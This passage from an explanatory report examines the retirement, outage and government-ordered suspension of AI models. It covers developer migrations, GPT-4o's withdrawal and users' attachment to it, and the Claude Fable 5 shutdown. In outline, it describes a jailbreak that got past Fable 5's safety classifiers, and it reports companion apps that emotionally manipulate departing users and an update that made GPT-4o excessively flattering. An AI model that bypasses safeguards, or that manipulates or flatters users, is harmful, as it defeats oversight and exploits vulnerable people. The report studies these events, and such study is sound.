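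Most repairs were nevertheless small. In 94% of migrations the programmer edited the program itself and not just a settings file or documentation, which Kim takes as a sign that the model's name was *hard-coded*, or written directly into the program. Usually it was in only one file, but in 26% of cases the programmer had to change it in three or more. The effort depended heavily on what the application did with the model:

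| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents and gives the results to the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The last row is based on only 62 migrations. In the sample that people checked, all three of the more complex types needed changes to eight or nine files and between 224 and 411 lines, so their exact ranking is uncertain, but the gap between them and the simple applications is clear.

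A customer that loses a fine-tuned model has to train another, but from 6 January 2027 even OpenAI's active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform. They will then have to rely on instructions to a standard model or move to another provider.

Counting lines of code also misses the work of checking whether the new model does the job as well as the old one. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mention a set of tests for this, though 11% of the changes added at least one line of testing code. Many of these applications may have been running again within minutes but giving slightly worse answers for months afterwards.

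Software that makes switching models easier and experience of earlier retirements both did little to make people act in time. About 3% of migrations took place in programs that already sent their requests through an *abstraction layer*, which lets a programmer switch models without rewriting everything else. Their repairs were fairly small, but 70% still came after the shutdown. In the 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner. With so few projects, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

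Of the migrations with a named destination, only 8% went to a different company's model. Another 16% added a second supplier alongside the original, and most of the rest moved to a newer model from the company that had just retired the old one. Kim concludes that developers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. Customers may have stayed partly because the newer model was the easiest to move to, and an emergency shutdown could remove that option.

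### Hospitals, banks and governments

Kim studied public code, much of it from small projects. Well-known projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, but popularity on GitHub is weak evidence of how a hospital or a tax office behaves. These organisations mostly keep their code private and may buy their AI tools from a software company that makes the changes for them.

Organisations such as banks and hospitals could be better prepared than the projects in the study. A bank may employ people to follow suppliers' announcements, and may have a contract with longer notice or the money to pay OpenAI for continued access. Such organisations could also be slower to recover. A programmer can change six lines in an afternoon, but a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records should test the replacement on its own records, and may need approval and staff training before anyone can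 use it. Commits do not record these preparations or delays.

A commit also doesn't record what people did while the software was down. Clerks may have only lost some hours reading files themselves, but a missed deadline or a patient kept waiting would be a worse loss. Anyone deciding on a shutdown needs to know about these losses, and would be mistaken to estimate them from the number of lines in a repair.

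There is also no good overview of how many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. Kim notes that investors and software professionals describe dependence on a single supplier as a business risk but do not measure it, and that researchers who map AI supply chains have mostly studied open-weight models. A regulator considering a shutdown would have to ask organisations which models they use, including those inside purchased software, and how long they could manage without them. Judging by the Zoho customer's question, some would struggle to answer.

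### The retirements of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI gave what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice so far. It set 23 July as the shutdown date for about fifteen models, mostly specialised variants and previews. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several others were to follow on 23 October, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of some of them. OpenAI said in an email, which a user posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring the models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

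OpenAI switched the models off on the planned date in October, according to Batista (2026) in *Fim de uma era*, an article in the Brazilian magazine BIT. Batista warns that the change affects particular versions, so programmers have to check the exact name in their code, and that a replacement may differ in its answers, costs and limits. The article gives no figures for applications that failed, and nobody else seems to have counted them.

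A month after the shutdown, none of the recent titles in the list of deprecation discussions on OpenAI's developer forum was about a mass failure on the day. This is weak evidence of a smooth transition, since people whose software broke may have complained elsewhere or not noticed yet. If Kim's pattern holds, fewer than a tenth of the late repairs would have been made in the first week.

The complaints on the forum are mostly about replacements. One developer feared that losing the image model gpt-image-1, part of the October batch, would spoil a game's visual identity. Others asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "genuine behavioral replacement", or protested that the January retirements came "without required notice". A more capable model may not be a substitute for these users, because they built their products around the old one's behaviour. Some people feel the same about a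 model they talk to every day, for more personal reasons.

### When four services failed on one afternoon

On 3 September 2026, users of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all had trouble within the same few hours. This loss came without notice, so it is a useful complement to the planned retirements, though it was very short.

*Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, gives the times of the outages in Slovenian time. Claude slowed down severely at 15:23, and Anthropic installed a fix at 18:16. Grok's users reported problems for about two hours from 15:45. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex became slow and unstable at 16:43 and recovered fully by 18:55. Gemini was down from about 16:45 to 17:15. By these times, all four had problems simultaneously for only about half an hour.

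The cause of the outages is unclear. Geo News' *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages* (2026) says users also reported problems with Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. A failure there could in principle affect several AI services at once. But those reports began at 17:12 Slovenian time, nearly two hours after Claude slowed down and about half an hour after ChatGPT did, so they do not easily explain how the trouble started. Monitor reports that Anthropic identified its fault within 15 minutes and OpenAI within half an hour, but does not describe either fault. Google and xAI, the company behind Grok, did not officially report a problem. People may also have rushed from one failing service to the next and overloaded it, but neither article gives evidence of this.

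Monitor remarks that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. People in Slovenia had to proofread their own texts and write their own code for the afternoon. Neither article reports on hospitals or other critical services, or measures how much work anyone lost. Most users can probably manage for three hours by waiting or doing the work themselves. Many tasks can wait until the next morning, but fewer can wait a week, so losses could grow faster than the length of the outage.

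The outages also give some idea of how much a second supplier would help. A company that used Claude and could switch to Gemini would have lost about half an hour instead of nearly three hours. But few of the projects in Kim's study were built to switch. And if a large service stopped for weeks, all its users would need capacity on the remaining services at the same time.

### From planned retirement to emergency shutdown

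Planned retirements are a good guide to how software will fail in an emergency, because an application that suddenly loses its model will produce the same errors, silent failures and conflicts over settings whatever the reason for the shutdown. They also show that an operator cannot count on a warning to prepare everyone, since some users overlook the notice and are caught by surprise.

Planned retirements are a poor guide to how many people an emergency shutdown would affect. OpenAI described one group of models it was retiring as having "declining usage", and by the retirement date many users have left. A company or government that stops a model because of a newly discovered danger is more likely to be stopping a current one, whose users have not yet left. No customer would have had the chance to move beforehand, so the shutdown would also affect customers like the roughly 18% in Kim's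 study who migrated in time.

How long the disruption lasts depends mostly on what remains available. If the danger is limited to one model, the developer can offer an older or weaker one, and a simple application might be running again the same day, as after an ordinary retirement. If the developer has to stop all its models, users must switch to another company's. Only a small minority in Kim's study did so, even with months to prepare. If the danger is common to every comparable model, there may be no replacement, and each organisation has to fall back on whatever manual procedure it has kept.

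OpenAI's retirement of its video model Sora 2 on 24 September 2026 is the closest planned equivalent to a shutdown without a successor. OpenAI recommended no replacement, and one user asked it on the forum to release the weights before the end. But customers had six months' notice to look for another company's video model, more time than an emergency would allow. The government order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a more direct test of an emergency shutdown, because it stopped a model that was only days old and gave users no comparable time to prepare.

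## What happens to people attached to a particular model?

Some people treat a model as a close friend or partner. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew, restored and later retired.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

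Users now had to pay for the restored model. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users had 15 days to prepare, which is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave more notice for later retirements from ChatGPT, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

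OpenAI said that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In internal meetings, officials gave a different reason for retiring the model, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. They had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move people to safer models. Keegan reports in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy* that a California judge had by then consolidated thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT.

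Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand for the model, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat.

Developers kept more access to GPT-4o than ordinary users did. They lost chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, in mid-February, after roughly three months' notice, according to VentureBeat. Other versions stayed available through the programming interface, but the newest fixed copy dated from November 2024, and Wu found that OpenAI had never released a fixed copy of the later ChatGPT version. Critics quoted in National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* said the remaining versions lacked the conversational depth they valued. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until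 3 April.

### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest. Lai collected 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers labelled them all by hand.

About 13% of the posts described practical dependence. These users had learned the model's quirks and built their work around its answers, and one called the sudden loss a "huge blow to business". About 27% expressed personal attachment. Some users had named their companion and believed it existed only in this model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Around 6% of posts contained both.

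Many users also objected to having no say. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The data fit that explanation, but complaining about a lost choice is close to demanding the right to choose, so the two were likely to appear together whatever caused the protest.

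When a model is shut down, people attached to it can lose a way of working, a relationship, or control over which model they use. One person can suffer more than one of these losses. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend, had "cried all morning", and asked to be allowed to choose it again.

National Herald mentions a larger set of more than 40,000 posts that Lai gathered from August to October, but gives no results from it. Wu's study is larger still, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts, so the categories are probably less reliable than Lai's. About 23,000 posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and Wu allowed up to two reasons for each:

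| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

Only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative. The campaigners wanted the model back and showed little interest in help leaving it.

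### Why the posts cannot show how common attachment is

A search for #keep4o mostly finds people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Users who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to use the hashtag, and neither did the families who blame ChatGPT for a death.

The number of posts also makes the campaign look larger than it was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of about ten posts per account in Wu's set. If GPT-4o had 200,000 daily users at the end, Wu's accounts would make up at most about 3% of them. A few people can write many of the posts, so Lai's 27% doesn't measure the share of campaigners, or of all users, who felt attached.

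People also write for an audience on social media, as Lai points out, and may exaggerate their grief. Others may have grieved without telling anyone. The posts are good evidence that these kinds of loss exist, but they don't show how many people suffered them.

### Earlier losses: Soulmate and Replika

Companion apps had already shown how people react when a company ends or changes their relationship with an AI system. In September 2023, users of the app Soulmate learned that it would close in about a week. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval to study their reactions within about a day, according to Scientific American. Fifty-eight users answered her open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown.

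Most of the Soulmate users in Banks's 2024 study described losing their companion as a death, either literally or as a metaphor. Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed, while others were distraught. Their response depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on another service, while those who believed it was bound to the app mourned it as gone for good. Dawson (2023) recounts in *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?* that one user, a Finnish IT specialist, told his companion he had to "rescue her somewhere else". The volunteers in Banks's study cannot represent all Soulmate users, and the study did not measure how their mental health changed.

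Users can mourn an AI companion when a company changes it without shutting it down. In February 2023, Replika temporarily removed its companions' ability to take part in erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that the share of negative posts on Reddit rose after the change and stayed higher for close to a month. In a survey, users who felt that their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health.

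Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four databases for research on such losses and found only 14 studies that met their criteria. Half were purely qualitative and none was a randomised trial. They cautiously conclude that the distress resembles what people describe after a breakup or after a bereavement that others do not recognise.

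### Does wellbeing fall after a withdrawal?

The broadest attempt to measure the effect comes from Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*. They identified 30 occasions when a company closed, restricted or changed an AI companion, including the first removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them they had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit, which gave them about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers then fitted a model of this form to the daily results:

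distress = usual level + existing trend + background changes + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The background changes were estimated from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. In the main result, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10% for an average disruption, and the odds that it expressed stress jumped by 6%. The odds of suicidal language rose by 12%, though the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%.

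The odds of suicidal language rose by a further 46% when a company removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship. The odds of lonely language rose by a further 49% when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as conversation exports, temporary access to the old model, refunds or mental health resources. Advance information alone made no clear difference to the immediate jump.

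These results cannot show that individual users became ill. Distressed members may have posted more after a disruption while contented ones stayed quiet, which would raise the average even if nobody's mental health changed. Do and colleagues generally included an event only if users had publicly objected to it or had lost access completely, so the average probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update. With only 19 events, the comparisons between types of disruption are also fragile.

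A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, but it studied a temporary break from AI assistants rather than the loss of a particular model. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Their general emotional state did not change significantly.

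This is evidence against assuming that losing an AI system is bad for its users. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and all had volunteered for a break they knew would end. Someone who loses a companion permanently and without consent is in a very different position.

### What a restoration repairs

There is no direct measurement of whether distress falls again when a company restores access, because Do and colleagues did not estimate that effect. But there is reason to expect it to differ among the three kinds of loss.

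A working method is the easiest to recover. If the same version returns soon, with the user's conversations and settings intact, the work can continue. OpenAI said some customers had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and the restoration gave them six months. Bringing back a version from 2024 would have helped much less, because these users had adapted to the details of the later one.

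A relationship can resume too, and some users thanked OpenAI warmly for bringing GPT-4o back. But they now knew that the company could end the relationship at any time. Do and colleagues call this "relational precarity", in which the user puts time and confidences into a relationship whose survival depends on the provider. Switching models mid-conversation would have made this worse for anyone who returned to GPT-4o for emotional support, since emotional conversations were the most likely to be sent to another model.

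The restoration did least for users' right to choose. They had their preferred option again, but OpenAI had made both decisions and kept the power to make the next one. It promised notice but did not say how much. To have any real control, users would need a commitment that the company could not easily change, such as the fixed minimum notice period that developers have for many models.

### Should attachment delay a withdrawal or hasten it?

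Some people want companies to treat attached users gently because companies invite the attachment. Lai argues that a company that deliberately designs its model to be a companion cannot treat retiring it as a purely technical change. Banks warns that people may grieve deeply without support if nobody recognises their loss. In a medical journal article, *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, clinicians describe distress after a sudden withdrawal as an expected response and possibly a matter of consumer protection. Warning users seems to help. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, users felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending an immersive conversation with an AI system, especially users who were strongly attached.

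Attachment can also be a sign that a product is harming people. Many companion apps use emotional manipulation when users say goodbye, which in some cases increased activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and linked this to less contact with other people. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered again about a year later, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep using a companion, so the study does not establish that companionship caused the lower wellbeing.

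Since 15 July 2026, China has banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", Sixth Tone reports. Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature that day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Some users tried to recreate their AI partners by uploading old conversations to other apps, according to Fortune (2026).

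People would protest at losing either a helpful companion or a harmful one, so we cannot judge which view is right in a given case by the intensity of the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If distress always counted in favour of keeping a model, companies could protect their products from shutdown by making users more dependent on them.

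The distress is still real even when the company caused it, but it should influence how a company withdraws a model more than whether it does. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) similarly argues that ending a companion is often essential, but becomes traumatic when the company does nothing to support the transition. For example, it describes Character.AI's ban on users under 18 as much needed.

If the danger is serious, a company can stop the model immediately and still let users export their conversations, issue refunds and direct them to human help. Temporary access, however, would keep attached users exposed to whatever made the model dangerous. Do and colleagues grouped temporary access with the safer measures, so their results do not show whether those measures would work without it. The clinicians warn that withdrawal itself may be especially risky for a few users with delusional attachments,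 and a refund or an exported file is unlikely to be enough for them.

### What the reversal in August 2025 shows

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch, and restored it because paying customers wanted more time and liked its style. Neither decision depended on whether the model was safe, though there were reasons for concern. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in part by reducing "unhealthy" emotional reliance. If GPT-4o was as difficult to make safe as officials reportedly said in private, pressure from users kept it available to the most devoted of them for another six months.

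The same pressure failed in February 2026, although the campaign was larger. Wu recorded more posts around the final retirement than at any other time in the study, more than 20,000 people signed a petition, and some users reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. By then most users had moved to newer models and OpenAI was facing lawsuits, so it had less to lose by retiring the model. A company that discovers a danger in its current default model would be in a position more like OpenAI's in August, because most of its customers would still be using the model.

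## What happened when a government order took Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it to the public. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. It also switched off Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected organisations. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline.

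### One model in two versions

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. That makes it useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Everyone else got Fable 5, which came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

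Anthropic and the government distrusted each other before the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Before the June release, Anthropic also told officials that it had given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations that were not on a list they had approved. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News accounts named SK Telecom, which called the suspicion baseless. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the flaw that set off the order may not have been the only reason for it.

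### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, though he stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

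Accounts of the next day differ. An official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source says the government cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

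The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, "until further notice". News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He relied on export-control law in a way that some lawyers dispute. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living there and Anthropic's foreign employees.

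CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not formally demand a general shutdown. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a check on its own customers would have missed people who used the model through an employer's software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may breach such an order if its internal tools or automated agents pass a foreign employee's request to the model.

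When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised what the letter meant and called Lutnick back that night, Lutnick told him that the goal was to take the models offline, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the government might have written a broader order.

### What the two sides disagree about

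Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as its model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

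Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes officials who say the company brushed off their concerns and claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

The government has revealed much less about the danger itself. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he identified the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the same department, as the office that does such work. Amazon's warning reached senior officials on Thursday and Anthropic got its deadline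 on Friday at 1 p.m., so any tests the warning prompted must have been quick. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the demonstration the company had seen revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In Anthropic's later comparisons, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested could also produce the one piece of code in Amazon's report that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic also said that US government testers had helped probe the safeguards before the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

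Both sides could be right about these test results and still disagree about the danger. Fox Business reports that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If so, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were only a small sample of what an attacker could get, and it would not matter much that weaker models could find the same ones. Similarly, an official told Axios that other models were left alone because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and only let through routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. To settle this, someone would have to test whether the technique can extract something that only a Mythos-class model can do, and neither side has published such a test.

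Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Security researchers also wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. These experts may not have seen everything the government had, and Anthropic itself ran the tests comparing the models. But on the public evidence, the flaw looks like a weak reason to withdraw a model worldwide.

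A short pause can be justified on weaker evidence than a long shutdown. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is true, Anthropic could have avoided nearly three weeks offline by accepting a few days. But a company that switches off a model whenever an official phones with an unexplained threat gives the government an informal power to shut models down. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

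### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The letter had set no conditions for a restart, and the informal conditions seemed to change. Sacks had asked for one flaw to be fixed, but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. According to the US official in Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. Agency heads approved the later changes one by one.

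The government and Anthropic restored access in stages:

| Date | Who regained access | Who was still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Approved US companies and agencies, more than 100 in all, could have Mythos 5 again | All users of Fable 5, and Glasswing partners outside the approved list |
| 30 June | Nobody new, but the government withdrew the licence requirement for both models | The same users |
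| 1 July | Fable 5 users worldwide, on Anthropic's own services | Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, to whom Anthropic promised access "as quickly as possible", and many Glasswing partners |

The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who used it. The approved organisations could let their foreign employees use it, so access no longer depended on nationality. Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

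Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong". That is not easy to reconcile with the official's account of rejected fixes, though CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed.

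The repair made the product slightly worse for some customers. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones were less likely to get through. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so it is hard to know how closely the restored service matched the original.

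Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists these promises, which appeared in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for joint research.

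Some of these promises have little to do with the flaw Amazon found, which suggests the government also wanted a more cooperative company. In September, Lutnick told Axios that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). None of the promises covers what customers would get if a model went offline again.

Anthropic has also proposed a way to judge such flaws in future disputes. Its draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, rates a *jailbreak*, or technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's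 account of Amazon's finding is right, the finding would probably get 0. An official who believed that it unlocked Mythos would rate it much higher. A shared scale would have both sides answer the same questions, but someone would still have to test their answers.

### What the suspension cost

Requests to Fable 5 began to return errors, according to *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, a post on the developer blog devtake. The post advised programmers to treat the model as gone and switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had left running. The National Law Review article told companies to check their software for hidden links to the suspended models, especially if the software automatically switched to the latest model. A business with such software could have started to depend on Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to use it.

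Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the loss "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters, but nobody seems to have published figures on stalled projects or customers who switched suppliers. Anthropic apologised on 12 June and thanked its users on 30 June, without mentioning refunds in either announcement.

Customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6. Perez recounts that OpenAI, under protest, delayed its release until early July at the government's request. An order against one company can therefore make other companies' products harder to get.

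The clearest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Axios writes, without giving examples, that the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so its partners should still have had the earlier version of Mythos. They may have lost more an improvement than a basic tool.

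The order drew attention abroad to how much foreign users depend on American permission. Within days it came up at the G7 summit in France, where allied governments called for cooperation on safety standards and Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. In Seoul, an Anthropic executive told reporters around 18 June that he was "very confident" the models would return in the coming days, but foreign users waited almost two more weeks for Fable 5. At the start of July it was still unclear when Mythos 5 would reach allied countries.

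Members of Congress complained about the government's method. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the order a significant new application of export controls and questioned what it meant for other AI companies. At the July hearing, Rep. Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

The worst effect of the order on Anthropic may be that it could happen again. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while investors knew that the government could turn off its models. Customers face the same uncertainty when they decide how much of their work to build on one model.

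### Why the case says little about a system in long use

Anthropic took the models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived and restored Fable 5 within about a day of the government's consent. Negotiation and work on safeguards took up almost all the time in between. People planning a suspension should therefore worry more about how long it will take everyone to agree to a restart than about how fast the operator can restart the servers.

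The case is much less informative about harm to dependent users, because people had hardly any time to become dependent on Fable 5. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that probably refers to how many could use it. All of them had been managing without it on 8 June. A programmer who had moved an application to Fable 5 on Wednesday could undo the change on Saturday, and the old code, instructions and tests would still fit the old model. If the shutdown had come after several years, the older model and the customer's manual routine might both have been gone.

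The suspension also caused unusually little disruption because most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without signing a new contract. They would not have had that option if the danger had extended to all of Anthropic's models.

The government's decision was also easier because it did not have to weigh a security flaw against a hospital's need to keep treating patients. Even so, it faced protests from researchers, lawmakers and allies, and it made its first exceptions after two weeks. If a health service relied on the system, officials might hesitate to stop it, or they might exempt so many users that the danger remained. We cannot tell from the Fable 5 case whether either would happen. We also cannot tell whether a shutdown like this is worth the disruption, because nobody has shown that this one prevented an attack, and if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used other models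 while Fable 5 was offline.

The missing restart conditions would matter far more for an older system. Most Fable 5 customers could go back to what they had used the week before and wait. A hospital that had lost its only system for summarising patient records could not choose how to respond if it were told only "until further notice". It could get through three days by asking staff to work overtime and postponing what was not urgent, but for three months it would have to hire and train people and perhaps sign a contract with another supplier.

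## When is it rational to stop if a choice cannot be reversed?

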